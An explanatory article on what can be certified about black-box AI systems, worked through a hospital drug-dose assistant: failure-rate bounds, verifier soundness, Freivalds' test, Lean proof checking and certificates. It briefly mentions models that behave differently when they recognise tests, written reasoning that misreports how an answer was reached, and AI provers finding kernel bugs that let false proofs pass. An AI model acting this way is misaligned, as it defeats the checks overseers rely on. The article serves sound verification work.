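# Guarantees for black-box AI systems: what can be certified without assumptions about the internals, and what each assumption adds

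## What a guarantee says and what it rests on

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement proved from stated assumptions, and it holds either with certainty or at a stated confidence level. Safety engineers use numerical bounds of this kind for jet engines and nuclear reactors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) concludes that current methods cannot yet support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. Weaker and narrower guarantees do exist, and anyone who issues or judges a certificate for a system needs to know which guarantee it gives.

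Many of these guarantees are model-agnostic, meaning they hold whatever the system's internals are. The verifier treats the system as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. Other guarantees require access to more than this, such as the probabilities the system assigns to each word of an answer, or the model's parameters.

Most of the systems covered here run on a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this probability as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), where wₙ is the next token and w₁, …, wₙ₋₁ are all the tokens before it. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually random, so the same question can get different answers.

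The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, weights are the strengths of those connections, and training adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes. Nobody sets them by hand. A large model has billions of weights, so it is very hard to work out from them what the model will do.

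### The dose assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to give its nurses an AI assistant that answers drug-dose questions. (The numbers here are invented.) A nurse names a drug and asks for the largest single dose she can give a 20 kg child. The hospital's dosing table allows 15 mg per kilogram for that drug, so the limit is 300 mg. An answer of 280 mg is safe, but 350 mg is not. The hospital will use the assistant only if it gives fewer than 1 unsafe answer in 1,000.

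That requirement needs a specification, the exact condition an answer must meet. Here, the answer must not recommend any single dose above the table's limit for the patient described. The requirement also needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer meets the specification. The judge could be a pharmacist, or a program that reads the dose from the answer and looks up the limit.

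An assistant that replies "ask a pharmacist" to every question never breaks the specification, but it gives no usable answers. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) describe the same problem for filters on model outputs, where a filter that blocks everything stops every forbidden output but is useless. They add that blocking can also be dangerous, because the withheld text may contain a warning or a remedy. A hospital would want a second requirement on how often the assistant gives a usable answer, supported by separate evidence.

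### Four meanings of "it is safe"

Write *x* for a question and *f(x)* for the assistant's answer. "The assistant is safe" can then mean any of four statements.

1. This answer is right: *f(x)* meets the specification for one particular *x*.
2. Answers near this input do not change: *f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* within a distance ε of *x*.
3. The average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000: if *X* is a question drawn from a stated distribution, Pr(*f(X)* breaks the specification) < 0.001.
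4. No input causes a failure: *f(x)* meets the specification for every *x* in a stated set.

A nurse reading an AI system's answer needs to know whether that answer is right. If the system recommends 280 mg and the dosing table gives 300 mg, she can check the answer against the table, but she does not learn whether the system will answer the next question correctly.

The statement about nearby inputs comes from research on image classifiers, where ε limits how far an attacker may alter the picture. For text, the distance might be the number of changed characters. The statement is useful because some changes, such as a misspelt drug name, should not affect the dose. But a stable answer can still be wrong, and sometimes the answer should change. If a patient's weight changes from "20 kg" to "10 kg", only one character differs, but the dose should halve. Whoever writes the certificate has to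 choose a neighbourhood in which the same answer is right for every input.

The hospital's requirement is a failure rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define this rate as a sum over all inputs, with each failing input weighted by how often it occurs in use. They call these weights the operational profile, and they identify the sum with a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the expected probability that a system fails on a random demand. A guarantee about the failure rate must therefore specify the operational profile, because the same assistant can have a different failure rate under a different profile.

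An average also doesn't show which kinds of question the assistant gets wrong. At 10,000 questions a month, a rate just under the limit means about ten unsafe answers. If 1 question in 2,000 concerns a premature baby, the assistant could get all of those wrong and everything else right, and it would still pass with half the permitted rate.

A guarantee that no input causes a failure has no such gaps. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the general form of the problem: for a network *F*, a set of inputs 𝒳 and a property *P*, decide whether *P(F, z)* holds for all *z* in 𝒳. If *P* is the hospital's specification and the answer is yes, the failure rate is zero for every distribution of questions from 𝒳. The answers may still vary with phrasing, since the assistant could reply 300 mg to one version of a question and 280 mg to another and be safe both times. The guarantee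 also requires a definition of 𝒳, and a certificate for "every well-formed question about one of our 400 drugs" is very different from one for "every string a person could type".

When a model chooses tokens at random, *f(x)* is not a single answer. Amer and colleagues treat the random seed as a second input alongside the prompt, which makes the model an ordinary function again. A failure rate is then an average over both questions and seeds, and a claim that the model never fails must hold for every seed.

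Amer and colleagues advise against writing rules as no-failure statements when the forbidden outputs are defined by their meaning or effect, as in "never give harmful advice". They recommend specifying a tolerated error rate under a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary. The hospital's requirement includes an error rate but still needs a distribution of use. It specifies no adversary, which is reasonable for nurses asking honest questions but would not be for a public website.

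### Certainty and confidence, sound and complete

Suppose the assistant took no free text, offered a menu of 400 combinations of drug and weight band, and always gave the same reply to the same choice. Someone could check all 400 replies against the table. If all were within the limits, the guarantee "no menu choice gives an unsafe dose" would be certain, provided the table was correct and the checker made no mistakes.

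With free text, the verifier has to draw a sample of questions, and the sample may not reflect the assistant's true failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 question in 100, ten times the permitted rate. A hospital that certified assistants after ten randomly drawn questions without a failure would pass this one about 90% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

A confidence level describes how often a procedure gives a true bound if the sampling is repeated. Bensalem and colleagues write a statistical guarantee in the form

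P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

with two small numbers that readers of certificates often run together. For the hospital, ε is the permitted failure rate, 0.001. The other number, δ, is the risk that an unlucky sample produces a false bound; δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. It does not mean that 95% of the answers are safe, nor that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being acceptable. The 95% belongs to the procedure.

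Bensalem and colleagues concede that a probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, which rules out failures, but they consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for learned systems in open environments. They contrast their position with a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers should establish exactly where a system is safe and operate it only there. The disagreement is less sharp for narrower claims, because engineers can sometimes prove with certainty that one answer is correct, or that a small network has a particular property, even when they cannot prove how the whole system will behave.

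Soundness and completeness are properties of the verifier (the checking procedure), not of the system it checks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) consider verifiers that return true, false or unknown. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. Suppose that a dose calculator inside the assistant outputs at most 290 mg for any weight between 18 and 20 kg, but the verifier's rough arithmetic can only establish that the output stays below 310 mg. The verifier certifies that the output never exceeds 320 mg, but returns "unknown" for a limit of 300 mg, even though the calculator never exceeds that limit either. This verifier is sound but incomplete because it can fail to certify a true property, so an "unknown" from it is no evidence of a fault.

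A complete verifier can decide every property of the stated kind, given enough time, though the wait can be very long. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), it either proves the property or produces a genuine counterexample. It would certify the 300 mg limit, and for a 280 mg limit it would return a weight at which the calculator exceeds that limit.

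Definitions of completeness vary. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property, and they note that a search for failures meets this definition if it approves every property for which it finds no counterexample. Such a search also approves many false properties, so completeness in this sense is worth little without soundness. A sampling procedure at 95% confidence is not strictly sound either, since it can certify a false bound, but it does so in at most 5% of repetitions.

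### Levels of access

What a verifier can prove depends partly on what the verifier can observe or do, which is what access means here.

| What the verifier has | What that allows with the dose assistant | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Type questions and read the answers | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model made each token, including tokens it did not pick | Grey-box |
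| Weights | Run the network step by step and inspect or alter any intermediate value | White-box |
| Training records | Read the training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Outside-the-box |

Papers define the access labels in the table differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes token probabilities and limited views of a network's internal values as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that runs another firm's model and has the logs and prompts but none of the internals. It also counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts data and code under "outside-the-box". A certificate is therefore clearer if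 it lists what the verifier had access to.

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Access to a system is separate from assumptions about it. Extra access can strengthen a guarantee only if the proof uses it, so a verifier who has the full weights but runs a model-agnostic test gets the same guarantee as one who runs that test without them.

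### What "no assumptions about the internals" leaves over

A model-agnostic guarantee still depends on assumptions, even in the simplest case, where an observer sees a system only as safe (0) or unsafe (1). For this case, *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) gives a method whose required number of observations does not depend on how the system works. But each observation has to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which may be unknown.

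The guarantee assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as inputs in testing. For a hospital's assistant, the test distribution is the mix of questions it receives while the hospital tests it, and the deployment distribution is the mix it receives in use. If the test questions come from adult wards and the assistant is then used in paediatrics, the bound still holds for adult wards but guarantees nothing for paediatrics.

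The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist overlooks half of the unsafe answers. An assistant that fails 16 times in 10,000, which is above the limit, then appears to fail 8 times, which is below it. The certificate would be wrong even if the statistics were done correctly.

Flaws in the specification can be harder to notice. The hospital's specification forbids doses above the table's limit, so it allows a dose too small to work, or a dose within the limit of a drug to which the child is allergic. Casper and Mindermann distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users and society. Mathematical proof helps only with verification. *AutoAssumption* (2026) runs into the same limit with Lean, a program that checks each proof against the formal problem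 statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches what people in the field mean by the problem.

Last, the tested system has to be the deployed one. The assistant consists of a model, the hospital's instructions to it, the dosing table it consults and perhaps a filter on its answers. Changing any of these produces a different *f*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Even without an update, the assumption fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

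Even the same weights can give different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 or 1 in the same number format, depending on the order of the operations. A test on the hospital's own machines includes these rounding effects, but a proof about the network as a mathematical formula does not.

### Answer, written reasoning and computation

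People use "the assistant's reasoning" to mean three different things. The first is the final answer, such as "give at most 300 mg". The second is the chain of thought, the text that many models write before answering, such as "15 mg per kg times 20 kg is 300 mg". The third is the internal computation, the arithmetic on weights and intermediate values that produces both texts.

The written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The model might have seen 300 mg so often for this drug that it had settled on the number before writing out the multiplication. Casper and Mindermann mention models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more evidence of this, along with work suggesting that the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

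*Position* (2026) describes a test of written reasoning that needs only the system's outputs. The verifier changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If that factor is the child's weight, the verifier can change it from 20 kg to 24 kg and check whether the answer rises from 300 mg to 360 mg. If the answer stays at 300 mg, the reasoning misdescribed the behaviour. An answer of 360 mg is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, since more than one mechanism could produce it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, argue that assessing faithfulness reliably takes causal tests inside the model, to find out whether the concepts behind the written reasoning drive the prediction.

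A guarantee about outputs can cover the final answer and the text of the written reasoning. A judge can check that the multiplication in that text is correct, and should if nurses are going to read it. Whether the text reports the assistant's actual computation is a claim about the internals, which outputs alone cannot prove without a further assumption linking the two. The hospital's requirement does not depend on this claim, because the rate of unsafe answers is the same whether the assistant multiplied or remembered the dose. The computation matters when someone wants to extend the result to questions unlike the tested ones. For example, an assistant that remembered 300 mg might repeat it for a 17 kg child, for whom that dose is over the limit.

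## Checking each answer instead of the system

A hospital that checks every answer before a nurse acts on it doesn't need to predict how the assistant will handle the next question. But the answers must be in a form that someone can check, and checking an answer must take less work than producing it from scratch. The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Its proof uses only the answer and the checking procedure, so the guarantee holds whatever system produced the answer, even one built to deceive.

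### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a computer sends two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, to an untrusted server, and the server returns a matrix *C* as their product. Repeating the work would take about 10⁹ multiplications, because each of the million entries of *AB* is a sum of 1,000 products. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test in the 1970s:

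1. Flip 1,000 coins to get a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two results agree, and reject it otherwise.

The test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications.

A correct *C* always passes, because *A(Br)* = *(AB)r*. For a wrong *C*, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. At least one entry of *D*, say *D*ᵢⱼ, is not zero. The wrong product passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, and entry *i* is

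(*Dr*)ᵢ = *D*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + (terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ).

With every coin fixed except the one for *r*ⱼ, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by *D*ᵢⱼ, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes a single check with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the server returns 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the two results are (41, 93) and (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Because the wrong entry is in the second column, the test catches it exactly when the second coin gives 1.

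If each check uses new coin flips, a wrong product passes twenty checks with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000. The twenty checks take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to repeat the work. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to language models, does the arithmetic in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) and draws the entries of *r* from the whole field. A wrong product then passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field, so one check is enough if the field has more than a million elements.

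These probabilities come from the verifier's own random choices, so they hold no matter who computed *C*. But the server must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column undetected. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make two correct results differ slightly.

A customer might use the test to confirm that a provider ran the model it promised. According to *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, an auditor needs more than the outputs to do this and must also have the weights, authenticated pieces of them, or some other proof mechanism. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights isn't enough. *Maverick* adds that the test saves no computation when the product is a matrix times a single vector, which is most of the work when a model writes one token at a time.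 The test also checks only the multiplication, so a provider can run the network exactly as promised and still return an unsafe drug dose.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code, can check far more than matrix products. In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a category of expressions, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the type of each submitted expression by fixed rules and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement.

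For the dose assistant, the statement might be "280 ≤ 15 × 20", and the kernel can accept a proof of it by calculating. The statement "350 ≤ 15 × 20" is false, so no expression has it as a type, and a correct kernel will reject whatever a prover submits for it.

Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the tools that search for proofs and fill in details. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the component that fills in details as untrusted by design. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel has to reject bad input on its own because an attacker can bypass everything else. An AI system that writes proofs is also untrusted, so its proofs have to pass the same kernel check.

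Someone who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust three main things.

- The kernel must apply the rules correctly.
- The axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, must be sound. Lean normally uses three, and a command lists every axiom behind a given theorem. The list also reveals any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets unfinished proofs through.
- The formal statement must mean what the reader thinks it means.

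The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes checks for different levels of suspicion and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and the prover submits the proof in a separate file. According to the *Comparator* documentation, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the user's statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the imported libraries are trustworthy and that the sandbox (an isolated area for running the untrusted code) has no vulnerabilities.

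### Proofs that nobody had read

People who relied on a machine-checked proof could usually ask someone who understood it, but in autumn 2026 this stopped being true for some of the most important results in mathematics.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives, so an efficient algorithm for doing so probably doesn't exist. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

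OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on 24 November. The conjecture concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. As Kalai (2026) describes it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, it held that a single polynomial in *d* and *n* limits the number of edges in the shortest route between any two corners of any *d*-dimensional polytope with *n* sides. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts the disproof because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. Huiberts also reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Nobody could store a polytope that large or measure routes across it, but a computer can check the proof that it exists.

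The proofs can also be very long. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that exceeds 50 million lines.

The OpenAI collection also allows a rough comparison between checked and unchecked work. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in the October release, around 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in a notice that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

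### Why the guarantee does not weaken as the prover grows

A correct kernel rejects every invalid proof, so even a very capable prover can't get one accepted. Greater capability only helps it find valid proofs that a weaker prover would miss. Most other evidence about AI systems doesn't offer this protection. For example, a person who judges an argument by how convincing it sounds may do worse as the system gets better at sounding convincing.

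But the guarantee depends on the kernel's code having no mistakes, and more capable provers are better at finding them. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura's postmortem traces the error to a missing check on certain complicated definitions, which let the proof include an expression that the kernel never inspected. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

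The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) cites this to question the value of second checkers, and he knows of no case where one caught an unsound proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. An AI system at OpenAI then found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence that independent checkers help, though Paulson is right that a second checker doesn't rule out an error.

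Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming standard set theory is. Claude wrote the program and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Some circularity remains, because the original Lean kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also still have bugs. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check the Riemann proof when it appeared in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being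 explicitly asked to.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A better kernel does not help when a formal statement means something different from what its reader believes. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the formal statement false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false version.

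The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately introduces one into Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and the altered statement uses this kind of subtraction in place of exact equality. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

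Real collections have a milder version of this problem. By Xena's count, 290 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results. Checking the statement can also be a large job. For a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

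The hospital could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its formal rule reads "there is a body weight for which this dose is within the limit". A dose of 350 mg satisfies that rule because the limit for a 24 kg child is 360 mg, but the patient weighs 20 kg. The hospital must also not let the assistant supply its own limit. The documentation for Comparator describes a similar loophole, in which a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and the solver defines the answer to be "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the proof trivial and valid.

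### Models that prove their answers

The AI proofs above are one-off results. For everyday use, a model would have to supply evidence with each answer. The theory for this comes from interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has much less computing power or data. The prover can't predict the verifier's questions, so the verifier will almost certainly detect a false claim.

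Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied the idea to the claim that a whole model's error is close to the lowest that any model in a given class can achieve. Estimating the model's own error takes only a modest sample, but comparing it with every other model in the class can take as much data as training. For one family of classes, whose complexity is measured by a number *d*, learning needs a number of examples proportional to *d*, whereas a verifier with a prover's help needs only about √*d*. In another protocol, the verifier mixes points whose labels it already knows into its questions. The prover can't tell which points these are, so it risks being caught if it lies about any point. For at least one class, however, verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

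A near-best model can still be a bad one, so this doesn't give the hospital its failure rate. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, moved the proof to individual answers. They trained a small transformer, with 6.7 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove it. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs and that

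4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. A model that answered 9 would fail the check, because no whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 add up to 9.

The model answered correctly about 99% of the time, but after training on example proofs, it could prove its answer for only about 60% of inputs. Training on proofs with intermediate steps written out raised this to 96%. These figures are averages over a distribution of inputs and could be lower on unfamiliar ones. The verifier still rejects every wrong answer on every input, so a bad model leads to more rejections, which take time, but not to more accepted errors.

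This works because greatest common divisors have a simple, exact check, which most questions people ask language models do not. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. These extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write down a checking rule, but there is no guarantee that wrong answers always fail unless someone can prove it for the trained verifier.

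### Certificates for parts of a language-model pipeline

Many practical systems contain parts that are exact even though the language model is not. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a boundary between the two. The model's output crosses it as structured data, such as a list of claims or a proposed action, and Lean checks a precise condition on that data. Each certificate lists the assumptions it uses, including those about the model's output that Lean cannot check.

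For the hospital, the structured data could be a record of the drug, weight, dose and patient number. A program looks up the drug's limit per kilogram in the dosing table and releases the answer only if the dose is at most that limit times the weight. Every released dose is then within the table's limit for the drug and weight in the record, whatever model produced it. The hospital has to assume that the record matches the question. If the nurse writes "20 kg" and the model records 30 kg, the program will release a dose of 450 mg. Having the nurse enter the weight in a form prevents that error.

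In Koomullil's medical example, an answer recommends a drug for a patient with poor kidney function on the grounds that the patient's kidney value of 22 mL/min is within the drug's permitted range. The drug's official label, which the system had retrieved, contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still be 95%. For Koomullil's certificate, a language model or a person first sorts each claim by whether the sources support it, contradict it, do both or do neither. The certificate then blocks the answer if the contradicted and disputed claims carry too much weight. The proof covers the weighing and the threshold, but assumes that the sorting is right.

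In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the certificate caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. To catch them all, a filter based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6%. Koomullil revised the hypotheses over several versions of the experiment before the reported run, so these results need replication on fresh data.

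A second experiment tested certificates for AI agents' actions on a computer's files. The agent proposes an action, and a small program carries it out only if it meets stated conditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected and none of the legitimate ones, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The proofs were valid throughout, but the other third of the unsafe actions got through because they met every condition Koomullil had written down.

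Koomullil also tried to certify that rewording a question would not change which documents a system retrieves. The certificate is useful only if edits that change the question's meaning move its numerical representation further than harmless rewordings do. This held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short questions that Koomullil chose for their difficulty. Nurses' questions are short, so a hospital would have to measure this on its own questions before relying on the certificate.

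### Checking the written reasoning

A certificate could in principle cover the assistant's written reasoning as well as its answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to attempt this. A language model translates each step into formal logic and identifies the premises it needs from the question, earlier steps or common knowledge. A solver then tests whether the step follows from those premises. For the dose assistant, a computer can check "15 mg per kg times 20 kg is 300 mg" as an equation, but someone has to look in the table to confirm the premise that the limit for this drug is 15 mg per kg.

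The solver's verdict is reliable, but the translation it depends on is not. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that people often confuse. The first is for an AI system to find any Lean proof of a theorem whose statement someone has already translated faithfully. The second is for the system to translate the written argument itself without changing its meaning. The paper proves that no algorithm can do the second task in general, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem on a standard scale of difficulty. It also shows that the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, do not correspond.

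This mismatch matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, because any valid proof will do if the formal statement is right. It does matter to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or who takes the Lean proof as evidence that the written steps are correct. A hospital is usually like the person who needs only the theorem, because its requirement covers the dose and not the explanation.

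A valid certificate also doesn't show how the system found the answer. An assistant that remembered the limit can submit the same certificate as one that worked it out. The hospital can ignore this difference while it checks every answer, but if it stops checking, the earlier certificates don't guarantee that later answers will be correct.

The check also cannot establish that the dosing formula suits the patient. That is validation, which Koomullil's certificates are not meant to provide. A pharmacist might know that a child with failing kidneys should get half the usual dose. The hospital can add this to its rules and check it too, but only after someone has thought of it, and harms that are hard to define cannot be written as such rules.

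### Does every checker miss some true cases?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that checkers also face a mathematical limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of data *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. It is low for a million repetitions of "0" and almost certainly high for a million random digits, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them.

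Hasan lets *x* contain an input, the system's output and the rule that the output must obey, and writes *P(x)* for "the output obeys the rule". The theorem concerns any fixed, sound system of proof whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For all large enough *n*, such a system can't prove any statement of the form

*P(x)* and *K(x)* > *n*.

To see why, suppose it could. A short program could then list all proofs until it found a proof of a statement of this form, and output the *x* in that statement. The program needs a fixed amount of code, plus the bits needed to write down *n*. If the code takes 100,000 bits and *n* is 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program is about 100,020 bits long. But it outputs an *x* that supposedly has no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction.

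The theorem is correct, and Gregory Chaitin proved its core in the 1970s. It rules out proving that *x* both obeys the rule and has high complexity, but the hospital only needs a proof that *x* obeys the rule. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all rule-abiding outputs above a certain complexity. Suppose someone attaches a million random digits to the record of a 280 mg dose. The record now has enormous complexity, but checking the dose still means comparing 280 with 300. The checker can't prove that the digits are random, but checking the dose doesn't require that proof.

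For some rules, no fixed checker can certify every answer that obeys them. Suppose an assistant writes programs that must run forever, as the software on a patient monitor should. If a sound checker could certify every program that obeys this rule, anyone could determine whether a given program ever stops by running it while searching the checker's proofs, until either the program stops or a proof turns up that it never will. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so any sound checker must fail to certify some programs that obey the rule.

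Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is good advice, but it doesn't avoid the limit, because Hasan already defines certification as the existence of a proof in the fixed system. The limit is tolerable because a sound checker errs only by withholding approval. When that happens, the hospital loses a usable answer but doesn't accept an unsafe one. It can also often choose a rule that is easier to check. For example, it can check whether a program finishes within one second on a given input by running the program.

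Ordinary computing limits are likely to matter sooner. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

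## Bounding the failure rate by testing

Some answers don't fit any rule that a program can check before a nurse reads them. The hospital can bound the failure rate on these answers by judging a sample of them before deployment. The bound holds whatever the assistant's internals are, but the hospital has to settle four things before the first test.

1. The input distribution. The hospital might draw questions at random from last month's log of what nurses asked.
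2. The judge. Here, a pharmacist compares each answer with the dosing table.
3. The unit of testing. One test could be one answer to one question, ten answers to the same question, or a whole conversation. The bound applies only to the chosen unit.
4. The stopping rule, such as "run 2,995 tests, then stop".

The hospital then freezes the assistant, draws the questions independently, counts the unsafe answers and computes the bound.

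### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is *p*. A randomly drawn question gets a safe answer with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent questions all get safe answers with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let α be the risk the hospital accepts of certifying an unacceptable assistant. A higher *p* makes a clean run less likely, so it is enough to do the calculation at the limit of 0.001:

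(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

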